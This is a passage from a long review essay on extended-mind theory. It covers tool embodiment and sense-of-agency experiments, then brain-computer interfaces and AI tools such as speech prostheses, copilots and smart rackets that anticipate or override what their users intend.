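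In *Dimensions of Integration in Embedded and Extended Cognitive Systems* (2015), the philosopher Richard Heersmink replaced the yes-or-no question with eight matters of degree: the direction and density of information flow, the reliability of access, the durability of the relationship, trust, how effortlessly the person uses the tool (procedural transparency), how easily she understands what it presents (informational transparency), how closely the tool is tailored to her, and how much it has transformed her abilities.

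Otto's notebook scores highly on nearly all of these, especially tailoring, since nobody else could make much use of it. A navigation app on a driver's phone responds faster, and she may trust it just as much, but millions of other people use the same map. She may also use the app for years without learning the town, in which case it has transformed her abilities by leaving one of them undeveloped. The scores describe both relationships well, but they don't settle whether either tool is part of a mind. Heersmink designed them to apply whatever the answer to that question.

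### The pencil

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that the whole approach rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? In the joke, Clark answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. Adams and Aizawa argue that showing that a tool affects thinking, even continuously and in both directions, doesn't show that it is one of the things thinking consists of. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro illustrates their point with a shovel, which may be indispensable for digging a hole but doesn't extend anyone's muscles.

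Clark (2006) answered that nobody had said the pencil thinks. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, but it can still be part of a system that does. This answers the joke, but it doesn't tell us which of the many things coupled to a brain belong to the system. The trust and glue criteria were meant to do that. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, though they think there is a good question behind the charge. They hold that cognition spreads across a coupled system only if the whole system takes responsibility for what it means. It is hard to see how Otto and his notebook could do that jointly, since only Otto would be embarrassed if the address were wrong.

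Adams and Aizawa also offer their own account of cognition, which Wheeler summarizes. On their account, cognition involves representations whose meaning doesn't derive from anyone's conventions, and it works by the kinds of mechanism that human psychology has identified. The ink in Otto's notebook fails the first condition because it means "53rd Street" only by the conventions of English speakers. But the account describes cognition as it actually is, and in *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* they grant that it could extend beyond the head. They deny that notebooks and pencils are cases of this, which leaves room for a future device that works more like a brain.

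### The embedded alternative

A rival theory, embedded cognition, accepts nearly everything Clark observed but holds that tools cause and support thinking without being part of it. Rupert (2004) gives the main statement of this view in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*. He imagines a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. The man could search a detailed inner picture of the room for someone matching his friend's description, but it is much easier to look for whatever is moving. Relying on the room saves his brain some work, but nobody would say that the room is thinking.

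Rupert argues that understanding one thing often requires understanding another that isn't part of it. Nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He thinks we should prefer the embedded view if it explains the same facts, because it requires less revision of what we already believe.

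He also argues that notebooks and memories differ too much for a science of memory to treat them as one kind of thing. To follow a conversation, people keep a running model of what everyone has said. Someone who tried to do this by writing in a notebook and flipping back through the pages would ruin the conversation. Clark and Chalmers had already given a partial answer with the example of Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory has a slow and poor connection to the rest of her brain, but who still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Speed matters far more for following a conversation than for recalling an address, so Rupert's example counts more against extended working memory than against the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his memory.

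Clark (2007), in *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, replied to Rupert that the cautious view could hide much that is valuable about how thinking works. This disagreement is hard to settle by experiment. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, argue that ideas such as the extended mind guide research by leading scientists to look for important tools, but are too abstract to yield predictions themselves. A psychologist can study Tetris players without deciding whether the button is part of anyone's mind.

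The choice matters more outside the laboratory. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024) point out that if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, a stranger who reads it while he sleeps is reading his mind. Some philosophers have compared destroying a person's phone to an assault on the brain. On the embedded view, both acts are still wrong, but as violations of the owner's property and privacy.

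### Everyone in the phone book

If trusted and accessible information counts as belief, people may have far too many beliefs. Clark anticipated this problem and denied that he would know everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* just because he had bought it and kept it in his garage. Rupert gave a harder case, telephone directory assistance. Otto can always ring the operator, does so whenever he needs a number, and accepts whatever number he hears. By the three main conditions, he already has a correct belief about the phone number of everyone in the directory, including people he has never heard of.

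The fourth condition, past endorsement, would prevent this, since Otto never endorsed those numbers. But Rupert objects that conscious endorsement happens inside the organism, so requiring it gives the organism back the special status that Clark and Chalmers had tried to remove. We could then just as well say that the organism is using the notebook. A defender can accept this, because a mind may have one privileged part and still have others. That reply is consistent, but it makes the extended mind sound much less revolutionary.

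The internet makes the problem larger. Clark thought that Google fails the trust condition because people evaluate what they find there. Smart answers that this is an empirical claim, and that people may well be less careful than they should be. He also points out that a phone, unlike a notebook, often doesn't contain the information its owner relies on. A driver with no signal still has the phone but may have lost the map, so the availability of the information is what counts.

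That information may sit in a database on the other side of the world, but distance alone is not a good reason to exclude it. Smart imagines surgeons moving someone's hippocampus, which is needed for memory, to another continent and connecting it to the rest of her brain over the internet. If she remembered things as well as before, we would probably still count it as part of her mind. But her hippocampus still serves only her, while a map database serves millions of drivers at once. That is a better reason than distance to doubt that the database is part of any one driver's mind.

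### A test by interference

Philosophers of science use a test called mutual manipulability to tell the parts of a mechanism from things that merely affect it. Carl Craver set it out in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), and David Kaplan later applied it to the boundaries of cognition. A component must lie within the system, changing it must change what the whole system does, and changing what the whole system does must change the component. For example, damage to the hippocampus impairs remembering, and asking someone to remember something changes activity in the hippocampus. Stopping someone's heart would also end their remembering, but remembering a street name barely changes the heart, so the heart counts as a background condition.

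Before applying the test, we have to say what the system is doing, because, as Miłkowski and colleagues stress, a mechanism is always a mechanism *of* something. Suppose the activity is Otto's finding his way to the museum. If someone changes the entry to 51st Street, he goes to 51st Street, so interfering with the notebook changes the activity. In the other direction, sending Otto to the museum makes him take out the notebook and turn to a page. This changes the notebook's position but not the entry, so the notebook only barely passes. If the activity is keeping track of a week's appointments, the notebook passes easily, since Otto adds and crosses out entries as he goes.

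A navigation app meets this test better. The route it displays affects where the driver turns, and if she misses a turn, the app works out a new route, which changes her next move. A road sign also affects the driver, but she doesn't affect the sign, so the test doesn't count everything that affects her as part of her mind.

But a friend reading the map in the passenger seat also passes the test. The car goes elsewhere if she changes her directions, and she has to think again if the driver misses a turn. She is a component of the system that gets the car to its destination, but not of the driver. Like the expert whom Brey's landlord hired, she can have purposes of her own. So a tool may pass the test by being part of a team, and we can't use the test to determine whether the team has one mind or whose mind it is.

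Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter add a technical difficulty. They argue that one cannot change what a whole is doing separately from changing what its parts are doing. If consulting the notebook is part of how Otto finds the museum, then starting him on the task is partly the same event as getting him to consult the notebook, not a cause of it. The experimenter therefore has to assume what the parts are before interpreting the result, but people in this debate disagree about what the parts are.

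### Whose mind is it?

The classic cases seem to avoid this trouble because the tool is passive. Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote, so when he trusts it without thinking, he is trusting his earlier self. Clark and Chalmers asked in passing whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped in, but did not answer. By the three main conditions he would, because he would find it easily and accept it at once. The forged entry differs from the others only in that Otto never endorsed it. A passive notebook that nobody tampers with meets the condition of past endorsement automatically.

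Clark did not think a tool had to be passive to count as part of the mind. He expected tools that continually adapt to their users to be more like parts of them, as the hippocampus is, and less like things they use. He relied instead on the human organism staying at the centre. In *Supersizing the mind*, he wrote that cognition is not "organism bound" but is "organism centered". Hutchins, in *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*, shows that Clark's view separates two questions. One is what assembles the extended system, and Clark's answer is the biological brain, which recruits the notebook and keeps it in use. The other is where the thinking happens once the system is running, and Clark's answer is across the whole system.

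Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied navigation on ships, thinks Clark gives the brain too much credit for assembling people and tools into a single system, because cultural practices do much of the assembling. Otto, for example, relies on writing, numbered streets and the habit of carrying a notebook, none of which he invented. In *Enacting Media*, Fingerhut (2021) goes further and says that the organism need not be the centre of control in some temporary combinations. His example is a phone that holds its owner's attention with a video and then redirects it with a message.

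The centre matters because coupling alone doesn't determine whose mind is being extended. Otto and the notebook are equally coupled to each other, which gives no reason to call the result Otto's extended mind rather than the notebook's extended body. In practice nobody calls it the notebook's extended body, because Otto wants to see an exhibition and the notebook has no desires. The answer is less obvious with two people. Clark and Chalmers allowed that in a very interdependent couple, one partner's memory might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto. Each might then extend the other, and the coupling alone wouldn't establish whose belief had sent them to the museum. Smart uses the term "human-extended machine cognition" for the reverse case, in which people extend a machine's processing.

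So Clark and Chalmers can call the extended mind Otto's because he put the contents there and because he decides when to use them and what for. The driver with the navigation app decides when to use it and what for, but she didn't put the contents there. She chooses the destination, but the route comes from software she has never inspected. If that software favours a road that suits the company running it, she will follow a preference that isn't hers, even though the app is still available, easy to use and automatically trusted.

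## Do people sense and control tools as parts of themselves?

Unlike the philosophical argument over Otto's notebook, some claims about tools can be tested by experiment. One is that the brain handles a practised user's tool much as it handles the body. Another concerns whether people keep their sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects, when a machine does part of the work. Experiments can't settle whose mind a navigation app belongs to. But if the brain always treated tools as separate from the body, or if people felt like bystanders whenever a machine helped them, calling tools extensions would look much more like a figure of speech.

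### Monkeys with rakes

The best-known evidence comes from Japanese macaques, which don't normally use tools in the wild. In 1996, Atsushi Iriki and colleagues reported training two of them to pull in food with a rake. The training took two weeks, according to *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, a later account from Iriki's group.

The researchers recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that combines touch with vision. Some neurons there respond both when something touches the hand and when the monkey sees something near the hand. The researchers moved food towards and away from the hand and noted where each neuron began to fire. After the monkey had raked for a short time, some neurons responded to food farther away than before, but not when the monkey had only held the rake. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence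 of material culture* notes that the change faded once the monkey went back to using its hand. Iriki's group concluded that the monkeys had incorporated the rake into their image of the forearm.

*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) argues that the experiment is too weak to support this conclusion. The neurons may have been responding to food that the monkey expected to eat, since the responses disappeared when the experimenters used inedible bait. The experimenters held the monkey's hand still but did not record small muscle contractions, which might also have affected the neurons. They also did not measure whether the responsive area grew by as much as the rake extended the monkey's reach, as the theory predicts.

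The comparison with passive holding shows that having a rake in the hand isn't enough. But it doesn't show whether the neurons registered a longer arm or food that had come within reach, because raking changes both.

Experiments on people avoid some of these problems. *The Embodiment of Objects*, a review, describes people who used a 40-centimetre mechanical grabber and then reached for things with their bare hand. For a while, they moved as if their arm were longer. In another task, an experimenter touched blindfolded people on the arm and they pointed to the place. After using the grabber, they pointed to locations farther apart for the elbow and the fingertip. So using a tool can alter the estimates of limb length that guide movement. But the change was in people's estimates of their own arm, measured when they were no longer holding the grabber.

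### Feeling along a stick

William James, cited in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, wrote in the nineteenth century that a surgeon's immediate perception seems to be of the end of his knife. People can also feel contact elsewhere on a tool. In *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body*, Miller, Montroni and colleagues (2018) asked people to say where an object had touched a hand-held wooden rod. In five experiments with uniform rods, four with ten participants and one with twenty, people located the contact accurately along the whole length.

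A rod has no nerve endings, so the information has to reach the hand as vibration. A struck rod vibrates in several patterns at once, which engineers call modes. The rod's displacement u at place x and time t is the sum of these modes:

u(x, t) = a₁(t)w₁(x) + a₂(t)w₂(x) + …

Here wₙ(x) is the fixed shape of a mode along the rod, and aₙ(t) is a decaying vibration at that mode's frequency. A blow doesn't excite a mode at the places where that mode leaves the rod still, but excites it strongly where the mode moves most, so the mixture of modes depends on where the blow fell. A different material changes the frequencies but not the ratios between them, and a tighter grip mainly affects the lowest mode, so the same information is available from many rods however people hold them.

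In a sixth experiment, Miller and colleagues gave participants a rod that was half wood and half foam, without telling them. People could locate touches on the wooden half but not on the foam half, where the vibrations didn't match what they expected from a wooden rod. This suggests that people interpret the vibrations using assumptions about the tool. When participants struck an object with the rod themselves, they relaxed their grip just before contact, which made the vibrations last longer, and they located the touch more accurately than when something struck the rod. This is the kind of coupling Merleau-Ponty described in his example of the cane, and it shows how someone might feel the kerb without consciously working out where it is.

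Brain recordings add less evidence than they seem to. The 2024 study *Alpha oscillations reflect similar mapping mechanisms for localizing touch* found almost identical patterns of certain brain rhythms when people located touches on the hand and on a tool. Makin and Krakauer had already objected to an earlier study of this kind, arguing that everything a person feels through a stick arrives through receptors in the hand. If so, similar brain signals are unsurprising. But the objection doesn't change the behavioural finding that Miller's participants located the touch on the rod rather than in the palm.

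### A hand, a hook and an extra thumb

A prosthesis replaces a missing hand, unlike a rod held in an existing one, so it should be among the devices that the brain is most likely to treat as a body part. Many engineers hope it is, because they think people abandon artificial limbs that don't feel like their own. Only about 45 per cent of people with arm amputations choose to use a prosthesis regularly.

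Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020), in *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, scanned the brains of 32 people with a missing hand and 24 people with two hands. Some of the first group wore a prosthesis for more than eight hours a day, and others never wore one. In the scanner, participants looked at pictures of hands, tools, cosmetic prostheses that resembled hands, and working prostheses such as hooks. In a part of the visual cortex that responds strongly to bodies, Maimon-Mor and Makin calculated how much the pattern of activity differed between each pair of categories.

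In two-handed people, cosmetic prostheses produced patterns of brain activity close to those for hands, and working prostheses produced patterns close to those for tools. In people with a missing hand, the two kinds of prosthesis were closer to each other than to hands or tools. This grouping tended to be stronger in people who used a prosthesis more (a correlation of 0.43), but how similar prostheses were to hands was almost unrelated to use (−0.03). In the 26 participants who also saw pictures of their own prosthesis, the brain represented it as less like a hand than two-handed people's brains represented a similar device.

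An earlier related study, *Artificial limb representation in amputees*, found that people who relied more on a prosthesis showed more activity in hand-selective visual areas when they saw prostheses. The two findings are compatible because an area can respond strongly to both hands and prostheses, but with a different pattern of activity for each.

Maimon-Mor and Makin studied people looking at photographs, and the brain areas that plan movement might represent a prosthesis differently. They also allow that the visual cortex may treat it as another kind of body part. But the result extends beyond prostheses. Makin and Krakauer report that the brains of London litter pickers, who use a gripper all day, distinguish it from a hand more sharply than novices' brains do, so expertise seems to make the tool more distinct.

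Makin's group has also studied a device that adds to the body rather than replacing a missing part. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, Kieliba, Clode and colleagues gave able-bodied people a second thumb on the right hand, opposite the natural one. The wearer controls this Third Thumb by pressing sensors under the big toes. Pressing with the right toe moves it across the palm, and pressing with the left moves it up towards the fingers. Twenty people trained with it over five days, with its motors on for about three hours a day on average, while 11 others wore a version that did not move.

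The trained wearers became better at touching the Thumb to each of their fingertips, even blindfolded. They could build a Jenga tower with it while doing sums. On questionnaires, they agreed more strongly than before training that the Thumb was part of their body and that they controlled it. Their sense of control increased clearly more than the comparison group's, but the difference between groups in sense of ownership was borderline (p = 0.057).

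The researchers also scanned the participants as they moved their natural fingers without the Thumb, which was not safe to wear in the scanner. After training, the brain activity patterns for the five fingers of the right hand were slightly less distinct from one another, while those for the left hand were not. This evidence is tentative because the direct comparison with the other group was not significant. A further scan of 12 people 7 to 10 days after training also suggested that the change had at least partly faded. Nobody knows whether such a change helps or harms the hand. Because nobody moved the Thumb in the scanner, the study can't show that the brain represents it as a finger. At most, it shows that learning to use a tool can alter how the brain represents the hand that works with it.

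"The brain treats the tool as the body" is therefore true in some senses and doubtful in others. People can use the hand's receptors to feel where something touches a rod, and using a grabber can change how they move the arm afterwards. Both effects could occur without the brain representing the tool as a body part, and evidence from visual cortex counts against the idea that it represents prostheses as hands. Defenders of the extended mind can accept this, because Sutton's complementarity, unlike a simple comparison between tools and organs, gives us reason to expect useful tools to differ from the brain and body they work with.

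Makin and Krakauer go further and say that no strong scientific evidence supports the intuition that a tool feels like an extension of the body. This is too sweeping if they mean the feeling itself, because the Thumb's wearers reported that feeling to Makin's own group. The evidence is weak for one explanation of the feeling, that the brain merges its representations of the tool and the body. People may feel that a device is part of them without any such merger.

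### The time between a press and a beep

The Thumb's wearers rated their control directly, but people who answer such questions may report what they think must be true. Psychologists have therefore looked for ways to detect the sense of agency without asking about it. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported that when someone presses a key and a tone follows, the press seems to happen later than it did and the tone earlier, so the interval between them feels shorter than it is. Haggard called this shortening "intentional binding". When something else moves the person's finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, the interval tends to feel longer.

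In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues explain how to measure it. A participant watches a clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds. She presses a button whenever she likes and hears a beep 250 milliseconds later. Depending on the trial, she reports where the hand was when she pressed or when she heard the beep. The experimenters compare her answers with those from trials where she presses without causing a beep, or hears a beep without pressing. The total binding is the shift in the reported time of the press towards the beep, plus the shift in the reported time of the beep towards the press.

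Coyle and colleagues tested 18 people in a study published in 2012. When participants caused a beep by pressing a button on a keypad, the perceived time of the press shifted by about 7 milliseconds and that of the beep by 36, for a total of 43. When they caused the beep by tapping their own arm, the total rose to 109. The researchers concluded that people feel more agency when they control a computer through their skin than through a keypad.

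That conclusion depends on whether binding measures agency, which is in dispute. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* points to experiments that found comparable binding without any intended action, and argues that intention makes at most a small difference. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* describes research that attributes binding to causation. If people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time than they are, binding shows that someone took the press to have caused the beep, but not that she felt in control.

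Recent results make the measure look even less dependable. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding weakens as people learn, although people who perform better generally say they feel more in control. In a 2026 virtual-reality experiment, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, 34 participants showed no intentional binding, and at the two longer delays passive movements shortened the felt interval more than active ones did. However, *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* notes that much research finds binding only with voluntary action. A study that measures only binding is therefore weak evidence about what people feel, and it is better to also ask them how much control they had.

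### Autopilots and helpful cursors

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory supervise a simulated plane as it followed a planned path. None had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Sometimes another aircraft got in the way. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to apply it.

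At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all of this. At the second level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer did everything and the participant watched. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After nine trials, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

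The delay felt longer with every increase in automation, and the ratings of causation fell. The fully automatic condition is hard to interpret, because participants had no button press to time and judged the delay from a green light and a sound instead. The other conditions are more informative, because participants pressed the same button to put the heading into effect in all of them, so the press can't explain the difference. Those conditions varied in how much of the deciding and preparing participants had done before they pressed it.

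The experiment was small and found no effect on time estimates at the shortest delay. The two measures had an average correlation of −0.84, but each person's correlation was based on only four levels of automation, and two measures that both change steadily over four levels will nearly always correlate strongly. Choosing and setting a heading also keeps participants busy, which might affect their sense of time whether or not it affects their sense of agency. The ratings don't have this problem, but they may partly reflect participants' knowledge of what the computer had done.

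Coyle and colleagues found a sudden drop, rather than the steady decline that Berberian and colleagues had found. In a second experiment, 24 people used a mouse to hit either of two identical targets on a screen. Software added to each mouse movement, carrying the pointer farther towards the nearest target. There were four levels of help, from none to enough to carry the pointer to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse. A beep followed each hit after a delay, and participants estimated the length of the delay.

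| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 milliseconds |
| Mild | −16.3 milliseconds |
| Medium | +9.9 milliseconds |
| High | +4.5 milliseconds |

A negative error means the delay felt shorter than it was, which Coyle and colleagues took as a sign of stronger agency. Between neighbouring levels of help, the error changed significantly only from mild to medium. The researchers suggested there may be a "sweet spot" at which a computer improves people's performance without weakening their sense of agency.

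This is a useful idea for designers, but the evidence for a threshold is thin. The drop was 26 milliseconds, while the spread between participants was about 70 to 86 milliseconds, and the overall test across the four levels only just reached significance. At the end of each block, Coyle and colleagues asked participants only whether they had noticed any problems, not whether the hits felt like their own. The answers suggest that people could tell when the computer was helping, even mildly.

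Participants always chose the target themselves. The computer inferred their choice from the first part of the movement, and the researchers designed the task so that it would almost never guess wrong. When the help was mild, the measure of agency hardly changed, even though the software was acting on a guess about what the participant wanted. We can't tell from the experiment what would have happened if the computer had sometimes directed the movement toward the other target.

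### Living with a device that advises

Some devices, unlike a mouse, stay with people all day. In *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency*, Duus, Cooray and Page (2018) studied the experiences of eight women in the United Kingdom who used or had recently used activity trackers. They describe agency as a pendulum that swings between the wearer and the device. By "agency" they mean the power to influence what happens, which a tracker can have without having goals or reasons.

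Brain-computer interfaces record brain activity and use it to operate a device or inform the user. For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had taken part in the first human trial of an implant that warned of seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, software estimated the risk of a seizure, and a hand-held unit showed this risk as a coloured light. The implant could not stop a seizure. The user decided whether to take medication, cancel a swim or carry on as usual.

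Some users gained confidence and a stronger sense of control. One woman felt that the device had become part of her, and that she had become more herself by using it. But the same kind of implant distressed others and made them feel they had lost control. Six volunteers are too few to show how common either reaction is, but their experiences show that a device implanted in someone's head won't necessarily feel like part of that person.

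The woman who felt at one with her implant was relying on a judgement she couldn't make or check for herself. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook, but she had no earlier knowledge of her seizure risk to compare with the device's light. Its warnings could therefore shape what she did all day, even though she still made every decision.

### Interfaces that guess

Other interfaces also do part of the user's action. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Kao and colleagues (2025) used a cap of electrodes to record brain signals through the scalp. Because these signals are noisy, the researchers added AI software, called a copilot, to infer what the user was trying to do and help do it. A paralysed participant hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the rate achieved without the copilot, and could move blocks with a robotic arm only with its help.

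In experiments like this, researchers set the task, so they can count how often the system reaches the right target. At home, nobody else knows which cup the user wants. If the copilot sends the arm to the most likely cup, an observer can't tell whether it detected the user's intention or replaced it with a good guess. A user who had chosen a cup before the arm moved can tell, but one who hadn't may accept the cup it brings and have no reason to feel that anything went wrong.

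Speech prostheses have the same difficulty with words. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Electrodes in his brain recorded his attempts to speak. Software estimated which speech sounds he was attempting, and language models helped turn those estimates into sentences. The system reached 97.5 per cent accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

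In simplified form, such a system looks for the sequence of words W that gives the highest value of

P(signal | W) × P(W).

The first term is the probability of the recorded brain signal if the person was trying to say W. The second is the probability of W as language, which the system learns from large amounts of other people's text. If the signal fits two words about equally well, the system chooses the one with the higher second term. An ordinary sentence therefore needs less evidence from the brain signal than an unusual one. This usually corrects errors, but it also makes a speaker's odd joke or rare word more likely to be replaced with something conventional.

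The system in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar et al., 2025) used no language model and turned brain signals directly into sound, almost without delay. The man using it could change his intonation, make interjections and say invented words, but listeners found the speech harder to understand than text from a system with a language model. So a speaker may have to choose between words that others can understand and sounds that depend more directly on what he is trying to say.

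An interface can also output something its user did not mean to express. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded some sentences that people only imagined saying. They also tested a safeguard that kept the system locked until the user imagined a particular phrase. This lets the user control when decoding starts, but not how much a language model contributes after that.

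These studies make it plausible, but don't establish, that a tool can feel like one's own while making part of the choice. Users of the seizure-warning implant described how the device felt, but it left the choice of action to them. The copilot and the speech prosthesis do make part of the choice, but we can't infer from their accuracy how that feels to users. A virtual-reality study, *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment* (2026), reports that even a limb that moves by itself may feel more or less like one's own depending on how it moves.

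A speech prosthesis would allow a direct test. Its software could record each time the language model replaced the word that best fitted the brain signal. Researchers could later show the speaker the substituted words, mixed with others, and ask which ones she had meant to say. The best-fitting word won't always be the intended one, so in some trials she would need to choose her words in advance. If she claimed the model's mistaken substitutions as readily as her own words, her sense of agency would be a poor guide to which words she had chosen.

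## What happens when a tool anticipates its user?

A speech prosthesis that replaces an unlikely word with a likely one finishes something its user has only begun. Tools without electrodes can do this too. In 2022 the philosopher Marta Pérez-Verdugo described a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her play. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) return to the example in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* because the player may feel only an unbroken flow of action, although the racket anticipates her and intervenes in ways she isn't fully aware of.

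Suppose she swings slightly too low. With an ordinary racket, the ball would hit the net and she would learn that her backhand was low. The smart racket predicts the swing's path from its start and tilts its face a few degrees, so the ball clears the net and the stroke feels clean to her. She notices the racket as little as Heidegger's carpenter notices his hammer.

When someone uses a hammer or a cane smoothly, that is decent evidence that whatever happens at the far end of the tool is her own doing. She is the only source of purposeful action, so a tool she doesn't notice must be following her. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that theories of the extended mind took this for granted. The assumption doesn't hold for the racket. A smooth stroke may mean either that the racket followed the player well or that it predicted and corrected her movements well, and she can't feel the difference.

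The corrected stroke still seems to be hers, and perhaps more hers than before, as long as the racket corrects towards a target she already had, such as getting the ball over the net. Spectacles also change what reaches the eye, and nobody thinks they take over their wearer's seeing. But if she meant to play a drop shot and the racket turned it into a drive because drives win more points, the stroke would meet a standard of good play that the manufacturer chose. If she hadn't decided on either shot, she would have no intention to compare the result with, and might well be pleased with the drive.

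### Tools that ought to be noticed

Interface designers usually aim for transparency. In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler (2018) argues that they shouldn't do so for devices that help people judge what kind of situation they are in and what to do about it. One example is a "cognitive assistant" for which James Kozloski of IBM patented the technology. It would monitor its owner's life, learn the patterns in it and predict what information she needs next, then supply that information or prompt her to remember it.

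Wheeler's argument starts from a 2013 experiment on deep neural networks, programs that learn to sort examples by adjusting many layers of simple processing units. Christian Szegedy and colleagues took a network that had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures, and altered some of the car pictures too slightly for people to see the change. The network no longer classified them as cars. Designers can add such pictures to the training data, but Wheeler compares this to flattening a lump under a carpet, which tends to come up somewhere else. He concludes that networks may divide up the world differently from the people who use them.

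Such a network could be built into a pair of glasses that labels situations as the wearer meets them. With practice, she may stop noticing the labels and simply act on them, for example by avoiding people the network has classed as threatening. Bad classifications could guide her for a long time before she caught one. If the extended mind thesis is true, the glasses are at least close to being part of her mind. The classifications would then be among her unconscious beliefs, and other people might judge her for them as they would for any other prejudice. Otto would be in a similar position if someone forged an entry in his notebook, but the glasses produce new classifications all day.

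The altered pictures are the weakest part of this argument because researchers made them to fool the network, so they don't show how often it would make mistakes on an ordinary street. But the argument requires only that a device sometimes classify things differently from its user without her noticing. Even a network that predicts very well which customers will complain might sort them by a feature that the shopkeeper would be ashamed to use.

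Wheeler sums up his remedy as "music not muzak". The Muzak corporation piped calm tunes into American workplaces when workers were alert and livelier ones when they flagged. It flattened the recordings' dynamics so that people would hear them without listening. Ordinary music draws attention, and nobody takes this as a sign that something has broken. Wheeler's model for a smart device is a map app that speaks its directions, so the driver is aware of being guided and can disagree. He calls this designing for embedded minds instead of extended ones, because he assumes that a tool must be transparent to become part of a mind.

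That premise is doubtful. Biofeedback equipment can make people aware of their own brain activity, yet the brain remains part of the mind when this happens. Wheeler raises this difficulty himself and suggests that the brain is then both seen and seen through. Facchin (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency, cognitive extension, and predictive processing*, argues instead that if internal resources can lack transparency in use and still count as cognitive, then by parity external ones can too. Andrada (2020), in *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, also allows for conscious attention within extended thinking. Otto pays this kind of attention to his notebook when he reads it. So a device that draws its user's attention might still belong to her mind. Wheeler's design advice holds either way, because a user who notices a classification can question it whether or not the device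 is part of her.

People can notice something without checking it, though. Wheeler's *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* looks for devices that work like road signs, which drivers notice without having to stop. It cites a gadget that Vaiva Kalnikaitė and colleagues clipped to supermarket trolleys. When a shopper scanned a product, the number of lights showed how far the food had travelled, and their colour showed whether it was organic. A cartoon face showed how her choices compared with a social norm. Shoppers said the gadget slowed them down but didn't disturb them, and they checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy.

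The slowing down is better evidence that shoppers paid attention to the device than it is for Wheeler's conclusion that they could assess it critically. Nobody can tell how far a tomato has travelled by looking at it, so shoppers had no way to notice when the light was wrong. A driver who follows a sign to Edinburgh Castle is better able to check the sign, because she can see the castle.

### Seeing through a tool and seeing into it

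A regulator who demands transparency from an AI company wants to see how the system works, which is nearly the opposite of what a phenomenologist means by the word. *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, uses both meanings. Transparency-in-use is seeing through a tool to the task, as with the cane. Reflective transparency is seeing into the tool, which can include learning about its algorithms and training data (information transparency), the hardware, energy and labour behind it (material transparency), or what using it does to one's own abilities (transformational transparency).

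Andrada and colleagues match these to two forms of agency from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Basic agency is the capacity to act. Strong agency adds the capacity to reflect on what one is doing and to organize projects over time. A driver in traffic mostly needs the basic kind, and an app that kept interrupting her with explanations would be dangerous. When she plans the trip at home, she may want to know why the app recommends one road, or to change how it selects routes. A well-designed app can go unnoticed while she drives and still let her examine how it works when she is at home. They contrast this with Edgerank, the algorithm that selected posts for Facebook's users. People could read their friends' news through it without effort, but could hardly inspect or adjust it.

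This gives designers options beyond muzak and music. The smart racket could stay unnoticed during the match and log its corrections for the player to study afterwards. She could then learn some of what she would have learned by hitting the ball into the net with an ordinary racket. But Andrada and colleagues acknowledge that even designers often can't explain how a trained network arrives at its output. The log also can't record what the player meant to do. Only she could add that, and she may not know what she intended during a half-second swing. And if a tool has helped her send a message or turn down a job applicant, an explanation the next day comes too late to prevent any harm.

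### An extended person or a pair

The player and her racket could be a single extended player or a team of two. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) uses different notation for each. If A is a person and E a tool, A[E] is the person extended by the tool, who still acts as an individual. A + E is a pair working together, whose abilities belong to them jointly. A[∅] is the person when the extender is missing.

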